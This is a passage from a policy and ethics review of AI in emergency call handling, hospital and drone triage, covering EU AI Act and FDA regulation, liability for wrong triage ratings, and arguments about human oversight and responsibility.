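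SAPEA's main concern about dependency is that European crisis services rely on suppliers outside Europe for data, software and computing. The review lists recent interruptions. In early 2025, US budget cuts shut down a famine warning network that European aid organizations used. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service disrupted websites and apps. Under one policy option, the EU would map these dependencies, require European providers or partnerships in procurement, and require crisis AI to run under European operational control. SAPEA acknowledges that buyers might have fewer tools to choose from at first and that services may struggle to leave existing contracts.

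This option addresses the famine network's problem better than the Amazon outage. European control would protect against a foreign government or owner withdrawing a service for its own reasons. But a European data center can also go down, and then a dispatch center needs a second system or a way to work by hand.

SAPEA offers a catalogue of options for discussion. The Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors gives firmer advice in a six-page statement published the same month, Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues' *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (2025). According to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*, the statement's recommendations include training staff to use non-AI tools as well as AI in crises. This would help limit both deskilling and operational dependency, provided that staff practice often enough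 to work quickly.

Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* reports that the Advisors also call for an inventory of AI tools, particularly those already in use. The training depends on this inventory, because a service can't rehearse losing a tool its managers don't know about. A third recommendation is a risk assessment that compares AI tools with other options. This might show that some services would do better to spend the money on more call-takers.

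### Emergency calls

In 2024, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), a nongovernmental organization, ran ten pilots in which European call centers tried AI products from four companies for call triage, translation and transcription, and noise reduction. Gizikis and Lonergan (2024), in *AI Special Project Final Report*, found considerable potential, but participants reported that the tools needed thorough experimentation and refinement before being considered for operational use.

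Three of the centers tested NatalíA, a program from Cestel that transcribes and translates calls. A Czech center made about 70 staged calls, a Basque center 25 and an Andalusian center ten. The Czech center gave the Spanish and Portuguese transcripts top marks and the Czech ones the lowest. Some transcripts had sentences in the wrong order or sentences that nobody had spoken. In the Basque tests, the program left out large parts of hands-free calls from vehicles. In Andalusia, background noise delayed its output so much that a fluid conversation was impossible.

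Triage software that reads a call transcript will inherit its errors. Gizikis and Lonergan report that the program couldn't recognize Czech questions that speakers mark by intonation alone. If a call-taker asks whether the patient is breathing, the transcript might therefore show a statement that he is. The call-taker would know it was a question, but a supervisor following several calls on a screen would not.

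Speech software has improved a great deal since 2024, so these marks are probably out of date. The staged calls are a more lasting limitation. The Basque center had good reasons to avoid live calls, since it didn't want to disrupt them and had privacy concerns about a cloud service. But the Czech center pointed out that real callers are stressed and may speak quickly, which a staged call can't fully reproduce. The project's main recommendation is that companies design for poor audio and strict data security, which may mean training the software on recordings of real emergencies.

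AI is one of two new subjects among the fourteen in EENA's *112 Day Recommendations* (2025), named after Europe's emergency number. Its advice on outages is about access to 112. After major national disruptions in many European countries, EENA wants governments to build redundancy into call centers and telephone networks and to prepare procedures that limit the harm. A cloud-based AI tool adds another connection that can fail. For security reasons, the Czech center preferred a version of NatalíA that runs on its own premises. Such a version should also keep working when the internet connection fails.

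APCO International, the association for public safety communications staff, is preparing a US standard titled *Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence Integration into the Emergency Communications Center*. It announced the standard on October 8, 2025, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, but doesn't seem to have published it yet. In late November 2026, the page still described the standard in the future tense and listed planned topics, including training, cybersecurity, ethical and legal considerations, and mental health support for call-takers, but gave no requirements.

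Call centers have not waited for the standard, and Seattle's dispatch prompts went live almost two years before the announcement. In June 2026 APCO International agreed with the company GovWorx to add APCO's call protocols to one of GovWorx's software products. Working with a vendor may help the association write realistic rules, but it also gives the association a stake in the kind of product the standard will probably cover.

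### Casualties seen from the air

ATRACT ("A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous Drone System to Support Battlefield Casualty Triage") is a military project with British public research funding. Its drone observes wounded people with cameras and sensors, and the software advises a medic on whom to treat first. Army Technology reports a hope that such drones will one day also help after natural disasters and terrorist attacks.

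*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* (Lee, Kenning and colleagues) adds beneficence, justice and non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) to the UK Ministry of Defence's five principles for AI. It is an appendix to Lee, Ahmad and colleagues' journal article *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*. A project team marks each of the checklist's eight sections as yes, no, partial or not applicable, and writes a detailed account that serves as an ethics audit.

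A badly wounded person can't file a complaint, so Lee and colleagues' form of appeal is to repeat the triage and update the casualty's status. This is quick, and medics should reassess casualties anyway because people deteriorate. But whether it corrects an error depends on the cause. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on teams of people and drone swarms in disaster response, cites a study in which drones failed to estimate heart rate in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. A second attempt may succeed once the casualty lies still, but it won't help someone whose skin tone the sensor reads badly. The checklist would be stronger if it required a person or a different instrument to repeat the assessment.

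Medics keep final oversight and must be able to override the system. Lee and colleagues also ask for instructions against both over-reliance and under-reliance, a problem that most of the medical bodies' texts leave out. They require the team to be able to trace which data and which model or rule produced a recommendation, record false positives and false negatives, and keep its documents accessible to outside auditors. After an incident, these records could help an investigator tell a software failure from a medic's mistake.

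The checklist is less balanced on accountability. The team is supposed to map everyone with responsibility, including developers, testers and people in authority, but the item on who answers for errors and oversees fixes covers only the period "from development to testing". Once the drone is in use, the text is most explicit about the medic's responsibility. A disclaimer makes ultimate legal and ethical judgments the operator's responsibility, and medics also remain responsible for keeping harmful bias out of medical decisions, which would be hard if the bias came from the sensor.

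Longo praises the checklist for insisting on "ethical hard stops", especially because a system for casualty triage should not quietly become one for surveillance or targeting. The report calls it the "CERN ATTRACT" checklist, but the project is called ATRACT and comes from British university researchers, not from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The phrase "hard stops" doesn't occur in the checklist, though one item comes close by requiring that the drone have no lethal autonomous weapons mode. The risk that the drone becomes a source of military intelligence appears only as a question to consider before deployment. A team that has to answer "no" to an item just records that answer. A hard stop would need a rule that the drone stays on the ground until the answer changes, and someone with the power to enforce it.

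The Aerial Remote Triage System, which Longo also describes, is a better example. It checks for major bleeding, walking, consciousness and signs of life, but has a separate violet category because its designers considered it unethical to classify someone as dead from a distance. This limit is part of the sorting procedure, so it doesn't depend on a supervisor remembering it under pressure.

Longo goes further than the checklist in assigning responsibility. In an illustrative table, interface engineers are responsible for showing uncertainty accurately, operators for monitoring the swarm and deciding when to intervene, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and management for training and procedures. Each role has its own records and reviews. After a failure, reviewers should distinguish overload or lack of competence from culpable rule-breaking and from reasonable disagreement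 with the rule. An operator who misses a casualty while supervising too many drones would count as overloaded, and the review should then look at whoever set the number of drones. Longo presents these proposals as working hypotheses.

Swarms also raise a problem that doesn't arise in the other texts. STEADFAST, the Dutch project for which Longo wrote the report, is exploring software that estimates an operator's mental state, for example from brain activity or eye movements, and adjusts the drones' autonomy accordingly. If the operator is overloaded, the software can take over some tasks. This may prevent mistakes, but it could also reduce human control just when the most casualties need a decision. Longo wants operators to understand why the autonomy level has changed and to be able to contest or override the change, but an operator who is too overloaded to supervise the swarm may not be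 able to do that either.

### When the system fails

Suppose an earthquake cuts a city's data network at night, while software is ranking emergency calls and drones are sorting casualties.

An agency that had followed SAPEA's guidance would be the best prepared. It would have identified its decision points, written explicit criteria for overriding the software, kept logs and rehearsed how to escalate a problem. It would also have paper fallbacks and systems capable of "graceful degradation", meaning they shed functions and hand control back to people when they can't run normally. But SAPEA writes for agencies in general, so each would have to decide who may declare the software unusable. The hospital framework by Rehman and colleagues at least tells clinicians to find out in advance who has that authority.

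EENA's advice might have given callers another route to the call center, such as by satellite. Under that advice, governments are responsible for preparing for outages. In the United States, call centers could not yet use APCO International's standard.

Lee and colleagues list safeguards to develop against drone malfunctions, outages and electronic interference, but they don't say what the medic should do if the drones fail. An ATRACT medic is with the casualties and can continue under existing triage protocols, but a commander who has seen them only through a swarm's sensors could no longer observe them if the link failed. The duty to keep a manual alternative should therefore be stricter for remote triage, and it would have to include enough people to go and check on the casualties in person.

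The texts are least specific about when someone should intervene. SAPEA tells agencies to define override criteria but proposes none, the ATRACT medic may override "if necessary", and Longo's table lets the operator decide when. Local discretion is defensible because a battlefield and a rural dispatch center need different criteria, but an operator who has no criterion must come up with one during the emergency.

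A service could write a simple rule in advance that when the person and the software disagree, staff act on the more urgent rating until someone has reassessed the patient. This would catch many cases in which only one of them under-triages. It would also increase over-triage, which a service can probably handle on an ordinary night but perhaps not after an earthquake, when every ambulance is already out.

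## Which principles the law makes binding

In the European Union, some of the professional bodies' advice on human oversight and accountability will become law. The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, but the duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 at the earliest, and many tools sold before then will be exempt. US regulation depends mainly on whether a triage tool counts as a medical device. When a patient sues over a wrong rating, courts apply older, more general liability rules, which the EU is now updating for software.

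### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

Point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and AI for emergency patient triage. Read literally, the wording on patients covers software that dispatches "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat this reading in a list of five system types, but then treat the triage systems themselves as high-risk, which is surely what lawmakers meant.

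EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* assures call centers that the Act regulates high-risk systems but does not ban them.

A company can't avoid the high-risk label by requiring a nurse to approve each suggestion. Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines its class, and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. Companies can claim an exemption for tools that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless those tools profile people. A tool that predicts a patient's risk from health data probably profiles that patient.

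The draft's examples include these:

| System | Class under the draft |
|---|---|
| Software that rates the urgency of calls to 112 and routes responders | High-risk |
| An assistant that listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot life-threatening emergencies | High-risk |
| Emergency department software that prioritizes patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis | High-risk |
| A chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | High-risk |
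| Software that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Software that estimates healing times for bed management | Not high-risk |
| A display showing a commander where casualties are and their body temperatures | Exempt, because it doesn't evaluate them |

Seattle's dispatch software would probably count as high-risk in the EU, since it listens to calls and suggests how to classify them. But this kind of software is hard to distinguish from a transcription tool, because both pick out keywords. A transcription error like the one with Czech questions in EENA's pilots could mislead a supervisor as badly as a wrong urgency rating, yet the transcription tool's maker would have none of the duties that apply to makers of high-risk systems.

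The commander's display would lose its exemption if it colored casualties red or green, because it would then be evaluating them. Drones that sort casualties are therefore high-risk, unless they serve only military purposes, in which case the Act does not apply to them.

These classifications are not final. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, took comments until July 23 and planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). It doesn't seem to have adopted them by early December. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission's view.

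### The overlap with medical-device law

The draft's emergency department example covers only software that makes no clinical assessment, and few useful triage tools are like that. The tool that Levin and colleagues describe predicts outcomes from clinical data, so in the EU it would probably be a medical device. European device law requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. AI devices that need this assessment are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act, and the deadline for Article 6(1) is later than the one for Annex III.

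The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets makers show that they meet the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device procedure, which avoids a second, parallel assessment. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because device law protects patients equally well. It may limit the maker's duties, including the duty to design for human oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

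Hospital triage tools could still fall outside most of the Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and none covers oversight or incident reporting. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. If lawmakers adopt the proposal for devices, patients will depend on whatever oversight rules device law contains.

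### A triage tool under the Act

Suppose a European hospital buys a tool that suggests a triage level to the nurse, and that all the Act's duties already apply to it.

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must build a system that people can "effectively" oversee while it is in use. The design must enable the nurse to understand what the tool can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or override a suggestion, and stop the system safely. The UK's Royal College of Emergency Medicine only recommends the right to override, but Article 14 makes it a legal requirement. The duty on explanations is weaker. The nurse must be able to interpret the output correctly, but the article doesn't require the tool to explain each rating.

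The nurse must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest goal, and a maker might argue that a warning on the login screen achieves it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness duty hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In triage, a warning would not remove a design cause such as a level already selected on the screen, or a contextual cause such as a waiting room with forty people in it.

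Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, but it doesn't ban out-of-the-loop systems, as SAPEA reads the Act as doing. It ties oversight measures to the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that some autonomy is acceptable. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually do so. Still, SAPEA is partly right, because a hospital or call center that ran a triage system without routine oversight would breach Article 26. An automated call system like Monterey County's could operate legally in the EU without a person approving each decision, if a competent supervisor monitored it and could step in. The Act doesn't specify how many calls one supervisor may watch.

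The hospital is the system's "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists a deployer's duties. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the tool works, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A nurse who would be punished for overriding the tool lacks authority, and one who has never learned to triage without it arguably lacks competence. On that reading, the article contains the Act's nearest equivalent to a rule against deskilling, but regulators would have to decide how much skill is enough.

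If the hospital has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend its use. Suspending it is safe only if nurses can triage without it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires a manual procedure or a rehearsal, so a hospital could follow its other duties for years and still have no staff who remember how to use the paper forms when it suspends the tool.

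Deployers of Annex III systems must also inform people when AI helps make decisions about them. A European call center with software like Seattle's would therefore have to tell its callers. The article doesn't specify when, and few callers would want to hear a notice during an emergency. It is unclear whether this duty also applies to triage tools that are high-risk as medical devices, because the paragraph mentions only Annex III.

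The hospital must keep the tool's automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months. These logs may be the only evidence of what the nurse saw before choosing a triage level.

### What the authorities would hear about

If the tool contributes to a patient's death or serious harm, the maker or the hospital may have to report it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the maker has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 if somebody died. A hospital that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the maker and the authorities.

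The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a case close to triage in which an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The harm doesn't have to follow directly from the software's error, and a longer hospital stay can count as serious harm. Temporary downtime that leads to such harm can be an incident too, so incident reports might also reveal operational dependency.

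Under this draft, makers need not report harm due to "unexpected errors" by users. A nurse's acceptance of an obviously wrong rating should not count as such an error, since Article 14 treats automation bias as something to expect, though makers might argue otherwise.

The causal test excludes more cases, because an incident counts only if the harm would probably not have happened without it. If a nurse would have rated a man with a torn aorta at level 3 anyway, and the tool gave the same rating, the tool did not cause the harm under this test. The authorities would hear about cases in which AI made triage worse, but not about those in which it failed to correct a human mistake. They wouldn't hear about near misses either, because a serious incident requires actual harm.

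Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and the draft limits these to significant, large-scale interference, such as a system that excludes people by ethnicity. Makers report physical harm separately under device law. A future count of triage incidents under the AI Act would therefore probably miss most of those in emergency departments and consist mainly of those in call centers.

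### When the duties start

The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems, partly because Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that makers are meant to follow. The rules for systems listed in Annex III moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

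Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter and has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so it probably has little effect on triage yet.

The exemption for existing products may matter more than the delay. A maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they were sold earlier. That should cover most public dispatch centers, but a private hospital could use an exempt tool indefinitely.

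The rule spares hospitals the expense of replacing working software by a fixed date, and it avoids rushed replacements that could endanger patients. But it also gives makers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, including designs that encourage automation bias. How long the exemption lasts in practice will probably depend mainly on how often a maker can retrain a model before the change counts as "significant".

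Employers already have a legal duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, but the Omnibus weakened it. They originally had to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Medical devices in the United States

US law has no equivalent of point 5(d). How the law treats a triage tool depends largely on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The FDA's safety requirements, and its requirement that makers report deaths and serious injuries, apply only to tools it regulates as devices.

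A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional by giving recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
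4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Patients are not health care professionals, so a symptom checker for the public can't use this exemption. A 911 dispatcher may not count as one either.

The FDA's guidance on these criteria isn't binding, but it shows companies which products the agency expects to regulate. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed Criterion 3 and so didn't qualify for the exemption. That rule would have covered most emergency triage tools. The revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out on January 6, 2026. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)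 found no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

Lawyers disagree about what the revision means for urgent decisions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reads it as keeping time-critical software under device regulation. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA dropped both time pressure and automation bias as factors, which would widen the exemption. An analysis in the National Law Review explains the confusion. The FDA deleted most of the language about automatic failure but left some in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. It also added a passage under Criterion 4 saying it will consider both the urgency of the decision and the level of automation.

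Urgency now probably counts against a tool but isn't decisive, so the maker of a triage tool may argue that a nurse can independently review its suggestions. A plain-language explanation, like the one in Levin and colleagues' tool, helps this argument. But Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* reports the FDA's reasoning that automation bias is more likely when clinicians don't have time to consider other information. A nurse with a minute per patient may have time to read the explanation but not to check it against anything else.

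The revision may also help tools that suggest a single triage level. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the agency could reverse this policy, and that the policy doesn't mean such software satisfies Criterion 3. The FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In triage this will often be debatable, because two experienced nurses can reasonably disagree about whether a patient is level 2 or level 3.

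Human review thus has different legal effects in the two systems. In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software can exempt its maker from regulation. In the EU, human involvement does not change the tool's class, and effective oversight is one of the duties that come with that class. The European approach seems safer for triage, where there is often too little time for proper checking. However, the FDA's guidance has the advantage of explicitly considering whether the clinician has enough time. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the "context of use" but does not mention time.

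### Who pays for a wrong rating

None of these rules gives an injured patient compensation. To get it, the patient usually has to show that somebody was negligent or that a product was defective.

Suppose the man with the torn aorta arrives at a hospital in Ireland, an EU country whose negligence law resembles that of England and the United States. This time he tells the nurse plainly that the pain was sudden and severe. The tool suggests level 3, and the nurse accepts it. An hour later the man collapses in the waiting room, and he survives with brain damage.

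To hold the hospital liable for the nurse's decision, the patient would have to prove that the nurse fell below the standard of a reasonably competent triage nurse and that this caused his injury. The tool's suggestion would be relevant but probably wouldn't excuse the nurse, since sudden, severe pain calls for a triage score of 2 whatever the tool suggests. If the nurse was negligent, the hospital would normally be liable as the employer, so the hospital, its insurer or a state indemnity scheme would pay. The hospital could also be negligent itself, for example if it had introduced the tool without training staff or had discouraged them from overriding it.

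Causation may be harder to prove. The court must find that under-triage probably changed this man's outcome, but going by the hourly mortality and the delays that Sax and colleagues report, it doesn't for most patients with a torn aorta. His case is better than most because he collapsed during the delay. He would still need experts to testify that a level 2 rating would have brought him a diagnosis and treatment in time. Many families with a genuine grievance about triage would lose on causation, with or without AI.

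A claim against the tool's maker could rest on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left the status of software in dispute. The man wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the tool was defective and that the defect caused his injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

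One wrong rating wouldn't prove a defect, because every triage method makes mistakes. The man would need more evidence, such as a pattern of the tool ignoring sudden pain. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if his claim is plausible. The court must also presume a defect if he shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm. Breaching Article 14 might qualify, for instance if the design gave the nurse no practical way to notice over-reliance. But if the maker had sold the same model before the AI Act's postponed deadline, Article 14 wouldn't apply to it, and he would lose that argument for compensation.

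The nurse's mistake wouldn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, because under the directive a maker remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. The maker could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital, depending on national law and their contract. The liability clauses that Rehman and colleagues tell hospitals to check may therefore determine who finally bears the cost.

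If the nurse acted unreasonably and the tool was defective, the man could sue those responsible for each, and they could dispute how much of the compensation each owed. If the nurse acted reasonably and the tool wasn't defective, he would probably get nothing. This could happen if he had played down the pain and nothing else pointed to his aorta. The Nordic countries avoid part of this problem by compensating many avoidable injuries from treatment without asking who was at fault.

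In 2022 the European Commission proposed a further law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped patients sue the users of AI, including hospitals. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence cases, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the United States, state law governs both negligence and product liability claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. An exemption from FDA regulation doesn't protect a company from being sued.

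In Ireland, the man's best evidence would be the log showing what the tool suggested and how long the nurse looked at it. Under the directive, he has three years to sue the maker, starting when he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The AI Act lets the hospital delete the log after six months, unless another law requires the hospital to keep it longer.

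## Arguments over oversight and responsibility under time pressure

Courts can decide who pays for a wrong triage rating without settling whether that party deserved the blame, or whether a nurse with only a minute to spare could have prevented the harm. Ethicists have arguments about both questions, but most of these arguments come from work on airliner and reactor accidents or from debates about weapons and government software. Writers on emergency medicine have adapted few of them so far.

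### What the ethics literature covers

*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* (2025) is a scoping review, which maps a field without grading its studies. It covers 27 papers published since January 2020. Thirteen are reviews, and only one is a normative analysis, which mainly argues what people ought to do. Eight tested models on existing data, four surveyed or interviewed people, and one is a position paper.

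None of the 27 papers is a prospective clinical study, in which staff would use an AI triage tool on arriving patients while researchers recorded what happened. The reviewers go too far when they infer that all research on AI triage models has been retrospective. They excluded papers without ethical or legal discussion, so they would have missed a clinical trial that reported only accuracy and waiting times. Their own discussion also cites a prospective comparison of two chatbots with triage nurses.

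*Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 33 English-language papers on emergency and intensive care. Transparency came up in 29 of them and bias in 24, but moral accountability came up in only 13 and the role of human judgment in 8. No paper was negative about AI overall. Lim and colleagues call most of the analysis superficial, especially on the urgency and high stakes that set emergency care apart. This judgment is their impression from reading the papers, since they did not grade the quality of the arguments.

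The earlier review concludes almost the opposite, that researchers have already worked out the ethical and legal questions in detail. Both descriptions can be fair, because many papers repeat the same long list of issues, but few argue about what to do when two issues conflict.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument has four steps:

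1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.
2. A maker normally hands control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. If it behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the maker is.
3. A machine that learns while it is in use changes its behavior in ways that neither of them can predict.
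4. For some of its errors, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

Matthias considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, and rejects the idea of having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. Such programs are for places without an experienced pathologist, and they would be unnecessary if an expert were always available. Most triage tools are different because a nurse is already there, but the objection applies to the calls that Monterey County's system resolved alone, and to New Orleans, where AI takes over when every call-taker is busy. Matthias adds that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do. A tool that draws on a patient's whole medical record has more information than a nurse who has just met the patient.

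The third step is the weakest for triage. If a maker freezes the software between updates, a hospital can run it on thousands of past patients and learn roughly how often it errs. Matthias anticipates this reply and answers that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for it. This seems to demand too much. If a hospital installs a tool knowing it will miss about three emergencies in a hundred, the hospital can't predict which patients will be missed, but it has chosen to accept the misses and can be held responsible for that choice. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of a self-adjusting elevator may similarly be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

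Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, though accountability includes several duties that require different amounts of control. An insurer can pay for harm it had no control over, and a vendor can explain an error it could not have foreseen. The remaining responsibility gap mostly concerns blame. Probably nobody deserves blame for some wrong triage ratings, but that was true before AI. For example, a careful nurse who underestimates the urgency of a torn aorta because the patient plays down his pain has made a mistake but does not deserve blame.

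### Blame for the nearest person

Even when it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, someone may still be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that this person had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

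One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. It hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage focused on the pilots. But two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbus planes, the controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor. Under the certification rules, an autopilot worked correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover went wrong, only the pilot could officially have failed.

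Triage software with a human in the loop can have the same structure. If the maker promises only suggestions and a nurse accepts a wrong one, the software has still done everything the maker promised. Corti is right that trained dispatchers make every determination in Seattle, but its assurance also assigns any mistake to them in advance. The US joint statement could even assign mistakes to physicians, who retain authority over decisions about patients they may not have seen.

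Operators can still be at fault under this argument. A nurse who hears about sudden, severe pain and accepts a level 3 has made an error, and Elish agrees that the operators in these accidents made errors too. Elish objects that inquiries often look no further than the operator's error. The article can't show how common this pattern is or whether courts follow it, because Elish chose famous accidents and studied public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones.

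A counterexample in the same article helps predict when this will occur. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the machine by the time the press reported them, nearly two years after the first one. In triage, when a patient collapses in the waiting room, investigators will turn within hours to the nurse who entered the triage level. If software slightly underrated one group of patients for two years, people would discover the error through statistics and would probably suspect the software's maker.

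Expecting blame also changes how people use a tool. Waitzman and Abramowitz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pre-hospital emergency medicine in Israel*, describe a model that can warn ambulance crews of a possible cardiac arrest during transport. It is unclear whether paramedics alone are liable if a patient comes to harm after they follow the model's advice or deteriorates after they override it. Waitzman and Abramowitz think this uncertainty pushes some clinicians to rely on the AI as protection and others to avoid it.

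They propose sharing responsibility among clinicians, institutions and vendors, and protecting clinicians who act in good faith. That protection would have to cover clinicians who override the software as firmly as those who follow it. A paramedic who followed the software can point to its recommendation as evidence of good faith, while one who overrode it may have only a hurried note. If courts or managers gave the recommendation more weight than the note, a rule meant to support independent judgment would reward automation bias.

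### Control before the emergency

*Meaningful human control* is a concept from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aim to define it precisely enough for engineers to use. They argue that having a person in the loop is not sufficient, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

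*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and would still do so if those facts or reasons were different. One example of failure is software that told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It performed well because most of the wolf pictures showed snow, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

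A triage tool could make a similar mistake with how a patient arrives, one of the inputs to the tool that Levin and colleagues describe. Arriving by ambulance is a reasonable sign of urgency, but software that gave it too much weight would rate a man with a torn aorta as less urgent because his wife drove him to the hospital. Overall accuracy figures might not reveal this. Evaluators could test for it by changing only the mode of arrival in a set of records and checking which ratings change.

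*Tracing* means that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use, even if that person was not in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when the accident happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to the systems that steer aircraft away from a collision. In a split-second emergency the default is to defer to the system, so much of the pilot's responsibility lies in checking beforehand that the system will allow the right action when it is needed. If the pilot checked this properly and the designers didn't do their part, responsibility traces back to the designers.

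Tracing is probably the most useful of these ideas for triage, because it assigns control to people who have time to exercise it. A nurse with a minute per patient can't investigate how the software weighs a symptom, but the people who chose its threshold had time to ask. Tracing also answers much of Matthias's argument. Even if nobody could have predicted a particular error, somebody decided to use an unpredictable machine, with or without adequate testing.

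Tracking doesn't specify whose reasons the system should follow. If a manager wants shorter queues and the nurses want fewer missed emergencies, a tool could track the manager's reasons perfectly and still be dangerous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, and that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also found an ambiguity in the debate that needed resolving to make the concept easier to apply.

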